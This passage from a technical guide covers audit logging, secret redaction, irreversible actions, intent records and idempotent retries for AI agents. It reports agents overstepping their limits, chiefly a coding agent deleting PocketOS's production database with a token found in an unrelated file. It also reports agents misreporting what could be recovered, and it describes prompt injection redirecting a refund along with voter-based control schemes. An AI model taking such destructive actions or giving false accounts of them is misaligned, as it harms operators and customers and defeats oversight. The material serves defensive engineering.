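The example token becomes `dG9rXzlmSzJ4UTdtVmI0Wg==` in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Anyone can quickly convert it back, but a detector that searches for `tok_` won't find it. Chen and colleagues show a skill whose developer had stored a secret in this form. Mishra didn't test encoded keys and expects them to reveal further faults in the detectors.

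If the operator knows the secrets in advance, it can search for those exact values. Willison (2026) released *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, a program that searches session logs this way before their owner publishes them. It also looks for common encoded forms of each secret. This method works well for the shop's own keys, but it can't find a password that a customer typed into a complaint.

A secret can also be split between two calls:

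```
call_51   read_file   characters 1 to 8    tok_9fK2
call_52   read_file   characters 9 to 16   xQ7mVb4Z
```

The first half is too short to match the pattern, and the second half lacks the fixed beginning. Each half has only eight characters, so neither can reach the threshold of 3.5 bits. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 invented sessions, splitting one credential in each session. Ordinary placeholders hid all the unsplit credentials but left all 200 split ones recoverable. Xia and Park's own program, SlotGuard, also hid the split ones because it stores protected values throughout a session. However, it can only protect a value it has already detected, and they haven't tested it on real logs.

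No kind of hash fully hides short values. Anyone can recover them from plain hashes by guessing, as with the refund amounts. Keyed hashes prevent that, but they still show which values are equal. If a field can only be "yes" or "no", the log contains just two different hashes for it, and a reader who knows the answer for one customer can work it out for all of them. The recorder should leave such fields out or add random data to them before encrypting them.

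### When redaction removes the evidence

Suppose a hidden instruction in the complaint led the agent to send the 120 euros to a stranger's account, and the customer says the money never arrived. If the log shows only `to_account: [account number]`, the shop can't tell from it whether the money went to the customer or the stranger.

The detector worked correctly in this case. Bank account numbers are one of the eight categories that OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to find, and in the invented texts it found every account number that followed a label. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that redacting too much can remove context that people need for reviews and audits. Better detection wouldn't help here, so the shop has to decide which fields identify the person or thing the agent acted on, and keep those recoverable. For the transfer, the shop could keep the full number in sealed storage and log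 the last four digits and a keyed hash, which would be enough to tell the two accounts apart.

Heavy redaction can also lead people to switch it off. In *How to make audit data visible?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, an administrator wanted to know who had signed which key but couldn't read the hashed entries, so they turned hashing off for the whole log. Another participant pointed out that Vault can leave individual fields readable. HashiCorp's *How to log data in audit devices without it being HMAC'd* explains how to do this.

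Redaction can also harm the agent's work if the model receives the redacted text. In Xia and Park's tests with four models, generic placeholders cut the success rate from at least 93.5% to 2.5%, largely because the models could no longer use the file paths. SlotGuard avoids most of this loss by giving the model realistic fake keys and shortened paths. But fake values are risky in an audit log because an investigator could mistake them for real ones. The shop should redact the copy that goes into the log and decide separately what the model may see.

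### When to redact and what to leave in place

The recorder should redact sensitive data before it writes anything to disk. Once a secret is in the log, it spreads to backups, search indexes and monitoring products, and hiding it on the screen doesn't remove it from any of them. Fixed rules are fast enough to run before each write. SlotGuard's took a median of 14 microseconds per turn, although its optional language model took about 0.7 seconds.

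Checks that need the original data have to run before the recorder redacts it. For example, the recorder can check whether an account belongs to the customer and store the result. If the log uses a hash chain, the recorder should redact each entry before adding it to the chain, because changing the entry later would break the chain.

A marker should then stand where the value was. With invented values, the one for the transfer might look like this:

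```
field       to_account
removed     bank account number, ends in 8841
rule        accounts, version 3
match       hmac:c07d...
original    sealed 89
sent        unchanged
```

The type shows what is missing, and the rule's version helps the shop find other entries if the rule is faulty. Without the last line, a reader could think the payment service had received the marker instead of the account number. If the model also received a marker, the record should include that, since models often misreport values they can't see.

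Xia and Park point out that a label such as `API_KEY` itself reveals that a key was there. This is usually worth accepting in an audit log, because a reader can't tell what was removed from an unlabelled gap. The recorder should store the marker in a field separate from the redacted text. Otherwise an agent could write `[removed]` into its own arguments, and a reader would think the recorder had removed something.

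### Replacing a leaked key

If a key gets into a log, deleting the entry isn't enough, because someone may already have copied it and whoever keeps the log can't know about every copy. Chen and colleagues found that developers had removed exposed keys from 107 code repositories, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies. Packages on npm are permanent, so Lakera advises treating any key in them as stolen from the moment of publication.

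Revoking the key makes every copy useless at once. The shop should create a new key, switch the agent to it, revoke the old one and then check the payment service's list of transfers for any missing from the agent's log. HashiCorp likewise told customers affected by the faulty update to look through their logs and replace any exposed credentials.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, 2,117 of which still worked. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 such servers, 53% of which relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Keys that expire within hours would limit the damage from an unnoticed leak.

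The shop can replace a leaked agent token in minutes, but it has no equivalent remedy for leaked personal data, such as a customer's date of birth.

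## Which operations count as irreversible

Tool calls differ in whether their effects can be remedied, just as a shop can revoke a leaked key but not a leaked date of birth. Someone who opens the log after a mistake needs to know what they can still do about it and how long they have, but an ordinary record of a call doesn't include either.

The effects of a call fall into three classes:

| Class | What the operator can still do | Example |
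|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Bring the relevant state to what it would be without the call | Reopening a ticket that the agent closed |
| Compensable | Make up for the effect with a further action | Refunding a mistaken charge |
| Irreversible | Neither | Telling one customer where another lives |

A refund doesn't undo a charge. The customer is without the money for several days, and the bank statement shows both transactions. If the customer's rent payment failed in the meantime, they may not think the refund made up for the charge. Whether an effect is compensable is therefore partly a judgement, so the record should describe the compensation as well as name the effect's class.

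### Four test cases

| Effect | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sent email | Reversible while the mail program is still holding it back | Compensable or irreversible, depending on the content |
| Soft-deleted file | Reversible | Irreversible after the final deletion, unless a backup exists |
| Dropped table with last night's backup | Mostly reversible | Irreversible once the backup expires |
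| Published secret | Compensable if someone can revoke it | The same, but a stranger may have used it |

Some mail programs delay sending a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. After that, the message is on a server the shop doesn't control. A second email can correct a wrong refund amount, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address. The same tool sends both messages, so an annotation that marks the tool as destructive or harmless can't determine whether a particular call is irreversible.

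A soft delete hides a file and removes it for good only after a fixed period, often 30 days. After that, the deletion can be reversed only if someone has a backup. A "reversible" label that was accurate when recorded can therefore be wrong by the time an investigator reads it.

A single call can have effects in all three classes. Suppose a shop's agent uses the database command `DROP TABLE` at 15:00 to remove a table of 18,200 orders. The last backup is from 02:00, and 31 rows are new or have changed since then. The shop can restore the other 18,169 exactly. It can re-enter some of the 31 from the payment service's list, but it can't recover a delivery note that a customer typed in at noon.

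Revoking a published key doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. If they have sent money, that transfer is a separate effect, and the shop has to find out whether the bank can recall it.

These cases differ in who controls the target system, how much time has passed and whether a copy exists. The shop can correct its own ticket database on its own, but it needs the customer's cooperation to recover a duplicate refund. Copies matter most for deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that can't air after an agent wiped it from a production server, which suggests nobody had a usable copy.

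A call can also make later mistakes irreversible without deleting any live data. The hosting company Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which can restore a database to any chosen moment. When a customer turns it off for a database on a single server, Railway prepares a change that also deletes the archive of past states, unless the customer removes that step before approving the change. The database keeps running, but a table dropped the next day may be impossible to recover. The log should treat such a call like a deletion.

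### Sagas

Database researchers worked on compensation long before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. A transaction that runs for a long time holds on to the data it uses and delays the others. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions T₁ to Tₙ, called a saga, in which each step finishes and releases its data. Each step has a compensating transaction C that makes up for it. The database then guarantees one of two outcomes:

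T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the second outcome the saga stopped after step j, and the database ran the compensations in reverse order.

Suppose the shop's agent sends a customer a replacement by express delivery:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Reserve the item | Release the item |
| Charge 30 euros for delivery | Refund 30 euros |
| Book the courier | Cancel the booking |
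| Email the delivery date | None |

If the courier has no free slot, the agent refunds the 30 euros and releases the item. The email comes last because it has no compensating action. If the agent had sent it first, the customer would be waiting for a parcel that would not arrive. A step without a compensating action should therefore come after every step that might fail.

A saga's compensations don't restore the exact earlier state. If a saga reserves an item and later releases it, another customer may have seen "out of stock" in the meantime and bought it elsewhere. A compensation can also fail, for instance when a refund times out, so each one needs its own record, linked to the step it compensates.

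Sagas suit agents less well than they suit ordinary programs, because an agent chooses each call as it goes. A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance and can prepare a compensation for each. With an agent, either the tool's developer has to supply the compensation or the harness has to find one just before the call.

### How rare rollback is in agent research

Research systems for agents seldom include a way to undo changes. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27, about 6%, expose a rollback mechanism. None of the works reported how often recovery from errors in an agent's stored data succeeds or what resources it takes.

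The survey's counts are estimates and cover mainly research papers, so they don't show what commercial products offer. The researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the share in agent research as a whole is probably even lower.

The 27 works also cover tasks of very different difficulty. Some restore a fact in the agent's own memory, some compensate a half-finished series of steps, and some try to undo an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider 27 almost certainly too high a count for the last group. They also discuss a system by Chang and Geng that applies sagas to planning by several agents, and point out that it assumes a compensation exists and that someone can reconstruct the original state. This fails when an outside effect is irreversible.

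Rollback can cause new damage. For example, if an operator returns an agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the model may write the payment request slightly differently the second time. The payment service then treats it as a new request and pays again.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A few days later its hosting provider, Railway, published *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab.

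According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and did so in nine seconds with an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account.

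Both accounts quote the same command, a web request containing `volumeDelete` and a volume identifier that begins with `3d2c42fb`. The command doesn't show that the volume belonged to production, so a log with the full arguments would have looked much the same if the agent had deleted a test volume. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Neither account includes Railway's reply or an entry from Railway's logs.

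Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that the backups disappeared with the volume because Railway stored them in it, and Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the call had made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Neither account identifies which copy Railway used in the end.

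More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

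The data loss was therefore reversible, but only by Railway. The disruption that Saturday could not be undone, because people had already come to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The agent's explanation had called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible". Like Replit's agent, which had wrongly said a rollback was impossible, it was unreliable about what its operator could recover.

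PocketOS could hardly have known that Railway kept disaster copies. Ten days before the deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) had asked on Railway's support forum about three months of lost production data, in a post titled *Volume accidentally overwritten*. Railway's support bot answered that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves. Either the bot was wrong or Railway didn't normally use its disaster copies to undo customers' mistakes. A customer who read that answer would have classed a deletion without a separate backup as irreversible.

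Railway then gave `volumeDelete` a 48-hour delay, but wiping a volume is still irreversible. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in May having accidentally replaced a database volume. The reply said that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it.

### What the record of an irreversible call needs

An ordinary record can be enough to explain a deletion, but a person trying to repair one needs five more pieces of information, and needs them quickly. The same is true for compensable calls, because compensation also has to start in time.

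| Field | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact target | Tell a production volume from a test volume |
| Number of items affected | See how large the damage is and whether it exceeds the plan |
| Old value, or where to find it | Restore the earlier state |
| Planned compensation | Start the repair without having to invent it |
| Deadline | Know when the repair stops being possible |

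For the dropped table of orders, with invented values, the additional part of the record might look like this:

```
call_61        drop_table
target         table orders, database shop-main, production
items          expected 18,200 rows, removed 18,200
old value      backup of 3 December 02:00, on another provider
missing        31 rows added or changed since the backup
compensation   restore table, re-enter rows from payment list
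deadline       9 December 02:00, when the backup expires
```

The recorded target has to include what the identifier refers to. In the PocketOS case, looking up the volume and recording its environment before the call would have shown the mistake in time to avoid it.

A count is most useful when it can be compared with an expected number. If the script that followed junctions out of the mirror had first counted the mirror's own files and stopped when it passed that number, most of the live project might have survived.

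If the old value is short, such as a ticket's previous status, the log can include a copy. For a whole table, it is better to log where the old data is stored, to avoid making another copy of the customers' data. That location must be outside anything the call can destroy. Operators should also check what a restore requires. For example, Railway can restore a backup only into the same project and environment, so a plan that relies on a Railway backup may fail if the agent also deletes the environment.

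The deadline for restoring data depends on which backup the plan uses. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. A shop that misses the first deadline can still restore a weekly backup, but may lose up to a week of changes instead of a day. The record should give the deadline for the copy that would lose the fewest changes and mention the others.

The recorder should write "none" when a field has no value, such as the old state for a sent email or the compensating action for a disclosed address, and "unknown" when nobody has checked. If nobody knows whether deleted data has a backup, the harness should treat the deletion as irreversible, even though the data may turn out to be recoverable, as it did for PocketOS.

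The harness has to record the target, the expected count and the old value before the call, because afterwards there may be nothing left to read. It should also send the record to a person immediately. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but an operator who opens the log once a week would usually miss a 48-hour deadline.

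## Writing down the intention before acting

Writing a record before the call also protects against crashes. Suppose the harness logs each call only after it finishes, and the shop's machine loses power just after the payment service refunds 120 euros on order 4417. After the restart, the log has no entry for the refund. The agent finds the ticket still open and refunds the customer again.

Before an action starts, the recorder durably stores an intent record, which describes the action. "Durably" means that the record survives a crash. When the harness receives the outcome, the recorder adds a completion record, which closes the intent record.

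### Write-ahead logging in databases

Databases have worked in this order for decades, using a technique known as write-ahead logging. For example, the shop's bookkeeping database may have to move 120 euros from the sales account to the refunds account. That takes two changes, and a crash between them would leave the books 120 euros short. The database avoids this in three steps:

1. Before it changes a balance, it writes the old and the new value to a log and waits until that entry is on disk.
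2. It changes the balance.
3. Once the log holds both changes, it adds an entry that marks the transaction as complete.

After a crash, the database reads the log. If the transaction is marked as complete, the database sets both balances to their new values. If not, it restores the old ones. If recovery itself crashes, it can start again, because setting a balance to 8,330 euros twice has the same effect as setting it once.

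### What changes with a payment or an email

The log entry for a refund describes a request to another company, not a value that the shop can set again. If the shop repeats the request, the customer may get another 120 euros. The shop also can't undo a refund or an email by restoring an old value.

The database also controls both its log and its data, whereas the shop's log and the refund are in two companies' systems. The shop therefore can't use an intent record to repair an interrupted refund, only to see which refund is in doubt and what to check.

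Agents make this harder because their actions have no fixed form. In Meta's *LogAct* paper, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) point out that write-ahead logging assumes transactions with known ways to redo and undo them, while an agent may run any code the model writes. Products such as Temporal and Restate help ordinary programs that use outside services recover from failures. They store the result of each step and reuse it after a restart instead of running the step again. But like sagas, they require a developer to lay out the steps and any compensating actions in advance.

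### The refund in five steps

1. The harness fixes the arguments. It waits for the supervisor's approval and any changes, and after that nothing may alter the amount or the payment.
2. It assigns an action identifier, which stays the same if the harness has to try again. Each attempt also gets an execution identifier of its own.
3. It stores the intent record and waits until the storage system confirms that the record is safe.
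4. It sends the request to the payment service, with the action identifier attached.
5. When the reply arrives, it stores the completion record, and only then passes the result to the model.

With invented values, the log then contains:

```
10:14:06   intent       act_901   create_refund   12000   order 4417
10:14:08   completion   act_901   succeeded       refund re_81
```

*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) explains that a hash of the arguments fails as an action identifier because two attempts with the same arguments may belong to one intended operation or to two. If the customer bought two lamps for 120 euros each and both arrived broken, two identical refunds would be correct. A harness that identified actions by their arguments would treat the second refund as a repeat and drop it.

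### Where a crash can fall

| Moment of the crash | What the log shows | Did the customer get the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is safe | Nothing, or a broken last line | No |
| After the intent record, before the request leaves | Intent only | No |
| While the request is on its way | Intent only | Perhaps |
| After the refund, before the reply arrives | Intent only | Yes |
| After the reply, before the completion record is safe | Intent only | Yes |
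| After the completion record | Intent and completion | Yes |

Four of the six crashes leave the same log. Adding a "request sent" record wouldn't remove the uncertainty about which one occurred, because a crash could come after the harness writes the record but before it sends the request, or after it sends the request but before the record is saved.

With the intent record, the shop still has only one refund to check. Otherwise, it would have to compare all the day's orders with the payment service's list to find out whether a refund was missing from its own log. A missing intent record means that the harness never sent the request, but only if every route to the payment service, including scripts, follows the same procedure.

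On restart, the harness should treat an open intent record as neither a success nor a failure. Joshi gives two acceptable responses. The harness can give the model a stand-in result with the text "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or it can refuse to continue the conversation until a person has settled the matter.

After a crash, Joshi's harness reports the stand-in result "outcome unknown" even for calls that never started. If the model requested three refunds and the crash came during the first, the agent would have to check all three. A harness that writes a separate intent record just before each call could report the other two as "not run".

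### The fields of an intent record

An intent record can serve an auditor, who wants to know whether someone approved the refund before it happened, and an operator, who has to clean up after a crash. They need different fields:

| Field | Example | Proves a prior decision | Serves recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | `act_901` | No | Yes |
| Tool and exact target | `create_refund`, payment of order 4417 | Yes | Yes |
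| Accepted arguments | 12000 | Yes | Yes |
| Rule applied, with its version | Approval above 100 euros, version 3 | Yes | No |
| Approver and time of approval | Supervisor 2, 10:13:50 | Yes | No |
| Time of the record | 10:14:06 | Yes, if an outsider can confirm it | Yes, as the start of the search |
| State before the call | No earlier refund | No | Yes |
| How to check the outcome | List the refunds on this payment | No | Yes |

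The arguments belong in both columns because an approval is of little use without them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists authorization bound to arguments among the conditions an auditor needs to confirm a claim about an agent. If the log shows only that a supervisor approved "a refund", the approval could apply to a refund of 12 euros or one of 1,200.

A dishonest operator could easily write the intent record an hour after the refund and backdate it. One remedy in Sharif's draft standard is a signed timestamp from an outside authority, which proves that the record existed by a certain moment. If the payment service's own list shows that it created the refund after that moment, the record came first. Sharif estimates that each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends requesting them in batches. But to prove the order, the harness has to wait for the timestamp before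 it sends the refund request.

The harness could also have the model state why it is making the call. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that adds two required arguments to an agent's shell tool: `type`, the kind of act the command is, and `reason`, why the model is running it. After the command runs, the harness compares this declaration with the changes in the agent's working folder and records any problem it finds. For example, this would catch a command that was declared as a read but deleted files.

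The declared reason is only the model's statement, so it belongs in neither column of the table. EPISTEME's journal records it only after the command has run. An operator who wants the declaration to survive a crash during the command would have to store it before the command starts.

### LogAct's shared log

LogAct makes the log the only route from the model to the outside world. Each action passes through four stages, and each stage adds entries to the log:

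1. A component called the driver queries the model and adds the proposed action as an intention.
2. One or more voters, which can be ordinary programs or language models, add votes for or against it.
3. The decider counts the votes and adds a commit or an abort.
4. The executor carries out a committed action and adds the result.

The log checks which components may add each type of entry. The executor, which runs code written by the model, can't add votes or commits, so it can't approve its own actions. To protect this separation, the operator also has to isolate the executor from the machines or processes that run the voters and the decider.

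The agent logs its intention before acting, so a voter can still block the action. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to divert an agent from its task. With an older model and no voters, 48.2% of the attacks succeeded. A voter with fixed rules cut that to 1.4%, but it also blocked many useful actions, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the first one's refusals, raised task completion to 78.4%. The rules were derived from the older model's runs, so they would probably stop fewer new attacks.

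After a crash, LogAct doesn't automatically repeat an interrupted action, because the action might already have taken effect. The restarted executor adds an entry that records the restart, and the model then proposes ways to inspect the situation. Those proposals go through the voters like any other action.

In the paper's recovery test, an agent had to compute a checksum (a short value for detecting changes) for each of 2,000 folders. The researchers stopped it after 1,184 folders, when it had become too slow. A second agent read the logged intentions, counted the lines in the output file and found that 816 folders were left. It also noticed that the first agent's code listed files inefficiently. After about half a minute of inspection and testing, it processed the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds.

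The logged code clearly helped the second agent continue the work. But this was one run of a task in which repeating a step does no harm, and the output file showed exactly how far the first agent had got. With a half-finished refund, repeating a step can do harm, and there is no such file to show how far the agent got.

### L3M and Joshi's harness

L3M, a system from Amazon, also writes first and acts afterwards, but a single component, the sequencer, makes all the entries (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). The sequencer collects new events, such as a message or a finished tool call, and works out from the log what the agent should do next. It stores that decision before starting the model call or the tool. If the process dies, the next one closes whatever was open, as if someone had interrupted it, so L3M needs no special recovery procedure.

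Eisenach and colleagues state clearly that this recovers only the conversation. Changing something in the outside world and recording the result are still two separate operations, and a crash between them can leave a call that someone has to check or safely retry.

Before a tool overwrites a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git's storage so that it can restore the file later. A mathematical proof shows that the restored file matches the original, provided that Git returns what it stored. The saved contents last only until Git's routine cleanup removes them.

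Under Joshi's simpler rule, the harness logs each call with side effects before the tool starts, and each result before anyone sees it. To test this, Joshi killed the harness four seconds into a 30-second command and then resumed the session. In all three attempts, the call was in the log and the harness reported to the model that the outcome was unknown. The command had stopped with the harness each time, but Joshi saw commands in other harnesses continue after a crash and finish later. An operator who checks the target system right after a restart could therefore be checking before the command has finished.

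For this rule, Joshi counts a record as "written" once the harness hands it to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before saving it to disk. The record survives if the harness crashes, because the operating system is still running, but it may not survive a power cut, as in the example of order 4417. To protect the record against a power cut, the harness has to force it to disk and wait, which is slower.

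LogAct's protection also depends on where the operator keeps the log. One version keeps it in memory and loses it in any crash. Another uses a database file on the same machine, which survives a restart but not the loss of the machine. A third sends it to remote storage. For refunds, the shop should at least force intent records to disk. Remote storage is better because open intent records would survive a broken disk.

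### The draft standard's rule on records before execution

The first version of Sharif's draft allowed an operator to write every record after the action. Developers who had built software for that version pointed out that such a log can't prove that a policy check ever stopped anything. The current version therefore requires each record to be labelled `pre_execution`, `post_execution` or `concurrent`.

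The draft requires the recorder to write a record before execution if an agent's decision ends in a refusal or goes to a person for approval. For systems that are high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, it also requires a prior record for any action that changes an outside system, moves money or hands work to another agent. A second record must follow with the outcome and should include the first record's identifier. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so under the draft it could pay out money without any prior record.

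Sharif's sample log of a 500-pound transfer shows that a record written before an action can prove that a decision was made and still be nearly useless for recovery. The record written before the payment contains an approval, the name of a policy and the estimated cost. The tool and the hash of its parameters appear only in the record written afterward. If the machine crashed between the two, the operator would know that the agent had approved something costing 500 pounds, but not which tool it was about to use.

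The sample also sets the prior record's outcome to `success`, which at this stage means only that the agent had permission to proceed. Elsewhere the draft defines `success` as "The action completed as intended", so after a crash, someone who searches the log for successful payments could count one that never happened. A separate value such as `authorised` would prevent this. Until the draft has one, readers have to check the label as well as the outcome.

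### What the extra step costs

Aegis, the program that checks each tool call before it runs, gives the best available idea of the delay. Nian and colleagues report these times over 1,000 consecutive calls:

| Share of calls | Added time at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 ms |
| 95% | 14.7 ms |
| 99% | 23.1 ms |

The timings include extracting the arguments, a round trip to the checking program, a scan for signs of danger and the policy decision, but not the time a person takes to approve a call. Nian and colleagues don't list forcing a record to disk among the steps they timed, so a durable intent record may take longer.

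Two other measurements suggest that storage takes more time than hashing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measured a median of about 48 microseconds to create a hash-chained record. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured 39 to 56 microseconds for an audit record kept in memory, but a median of 6.34 milliseconds in a product that writes to a database. The last figure comes from only 20 records, and the product differs from the test program in other ways.

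Even so, the delay hardly matters for an agent. At the median Aegis time, 5,000 calls a day would add about 40 seconds in total. The shop can avoid some of this delay by writing intent records only for calls that may change something.

### Refusing to act when the log can't be written

Sometimes the recorder can't store the intent record because the disk is full or the log server is down. The harness can then make the refund anyway, which is called failing open, or refuse to make it, which is called failing closed.

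The main argument for refusing is that unrecorded actions would otherwise happen just when they are most dangerous. A full disk or a broken connection often comes shortly before a crash, and after the crash nobody would know which refunds to check. Anyone who wanted to hide an action could also disable the log first. An agent could disable the log by accident, for instance by filling the disk with temporary files. If the harness sometimes acts without an intent record, the shop can't conclude from a missing record that the harness never sent the request.

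*Mandato* (2026) describes a planned test of such a rule. The test would restart the paper's checking program and cut off the service that makes the decisions while calls are under way, then count the calls that reached the tools without a record. Any such call would count as a defect.

Under this rule, a fault in the log stops all the work. A log server that fails on a Saturday could leave hundreds of customers without refunds until Monday, even though the payment service is working. Staff under pressure may then issue refunds by hand, which leaves even less of a record, or switch the rule off and forget to restore it. For some agents, a delay is worse than a missing record. If an agent blocks stolen bank cards, a thief can keep spending while the agent waits for the log.

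This objection is a reason to exempt some calls from the rule, but not refunds. A customer can wait an hour for a 120-euro refund, and the shop can make long stoppages rare by giving the recorder a second place to write. Look-ups that can't send data outside the company can continue while the log is down. For urgent actions such as blocking a card, the operator should authorize the harness in advance to act without the log, and have it alert a person each time.

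The log can also fail after the payment service has made the refund, when it is too late to refuse it. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) made evidence writes fail in a strict system, which left 75 of 100 test actions unresolved. After such a failure, the harness shouldn't repeat or reverse the refund. It should keep the payment service's reply in memory, retry storing the completion record, and start no new refunds until the record is stored. If the harness crashes before then, the intent record stays open and shows the shop which refund to check.

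## Finding out whether an interrupted action happened

After a crash, the shop's log may contain an intent record for the refund of 120 euros on order 4417 but no completion record. The harness could send the request again, assume that it worked, or assume that it failed. Whether any of these is right depends on what happened at the payment service:

| Reaction | The request never arrived | The refund went through, but the reply was lost | The request is delayed and arrives later |
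|---|---|---|---|
| Send it again | Customer gets 120 euros | Customer gets 240 | Customer gets 240 |
| Assume success | Customer gets nothing, log says paid | Correct | Correct in the end |
| Assume failure | Log is correct, customer still waits | Customer gets 120, log says unpaid | Customer gets 120, log says unpaid |

The harness's own log doesn't show which column applies. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* points out that reversing the action is also a guess. If the shop decides the refund was a mistake and charges the customer 120 euros to cancel it, but the refund never went through, the customer has paid 120 euros for nothing.

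### How an idempotency key works

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket to "closed" is idempotent, but refunding 120 euros is not. An idempotency key is an identifier that the harness sends with a request so that the target system can recognise a repeat and carry the request out at most once. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, an Internet-Draft, propose common rules for web services:

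| What the service receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Carry out the request |
| A known key, after the original request finished | Return the original result, whether success or error |
| A known key, while the original request is still running | Return a "conflict" error |
| A known key with different contents | Refuse the request |

Stripe and Adyen both accept such keys, but a service that doesn't support them may ignore them. Jena and Dalal warn that a client can't assume a service will honor a key without knowing that service. The shop can check by sending the same refund twice with the same key from a test account.

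Keys also expire. According to *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. If the shop's machine crashes on Friday evening and the harness resends the refund request on Monday with the same key, the customer may be refunded twice. The intent record should therefore include the key's expiry time.

An agent may also reach a service through an interface that doesn't require keys. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol that requires a key in ordinary web requests but not in its MCP version. In the paper's formal model, repeating a request without a key can repeat both the payment and the order.

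### Looking up the outcome

A key limits the number of refunds to one, but the shop learns whether there was a refund only if it sends the request again and gets the stored result. Sometimes it shouldn't do that, for instance because the key has expired or the supervisor has withdrawn the approval. The shop then needs reconciliation, which means checking the target system to learn whether the interrupted action took effect. For the refund it could work like this:

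1. The harness takes the action identifier, the payment and the accepted amount from the intent record.
2. It searches the payment service's list for a refund with that identifier.
3. If it finds one, it compares the payment and the amount. If both match, it writes a completion record saying that it found the refund by looking it up.
4. If the identifier matches but the amount doesn't, it stops and alerts a person.
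5. If it finds nothing, it leaves the matter open until it has grounds for a retry.

The harness needs to search by an identifier that it attached to the action. UT Austin's *Transactions prevent; convergence repairs*, a set of lecture slides, warns against adopting something because it looks right. If a colleague refunded 120 euros on the same payment for another broken item, a search by amount would return that refund even if the agent's never went through. If the service has no field for keys, the harness can put the identifier in a searchable text field, such as the refund's description.

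Finding nothing is not enough to justify a retry. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a precise rule:

retry allowed = protected by a key ∨ for all w ∈ W: ended(w) ∧ no effect(w)

Without a valid idempotency key, the harness may retry only if what it has seen is enough to establish that the original request has ended without an effect. An empty list of refunds isn't enough, because the request may still be on its way, or the refund may have been made but not yet appear in the list.

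### Requests that arrive late

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose a refund request times out at t₀ and the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. The request might never take effect, or it might take effect at t₀ + δ and become visible to lookups after a further lag λ. To guarantee a refund within time T of the timeout in the first case, the harness has to resend the request by t₀ + T. If δ is greater than T + λ, every lookup until then gives the same answer in both cases, so the harness also resends in the second case and the customer gets two refunds.

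If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the timeout, the harness can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check. Few services publish such a limit.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs of a simulation of six services. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Giving every write an optional key lowered the overall duplicate rate of four models from 28% to 4%.

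Waiting worked well for short, predictable delays. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got exactly one effect in 99% of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. A harness that attached keys reached 94% in a minute and a half.

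### Why keys are harder for agents

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if every attempt carries the same key, and a model that resumes from a checkpoint may rewrite the request with a different one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a state saved before a simulated bank transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent generated a new identifier, so the bank treated the request as new and made the transfer twice. Another 10 trials without a return to the saved state produced no duplicates.

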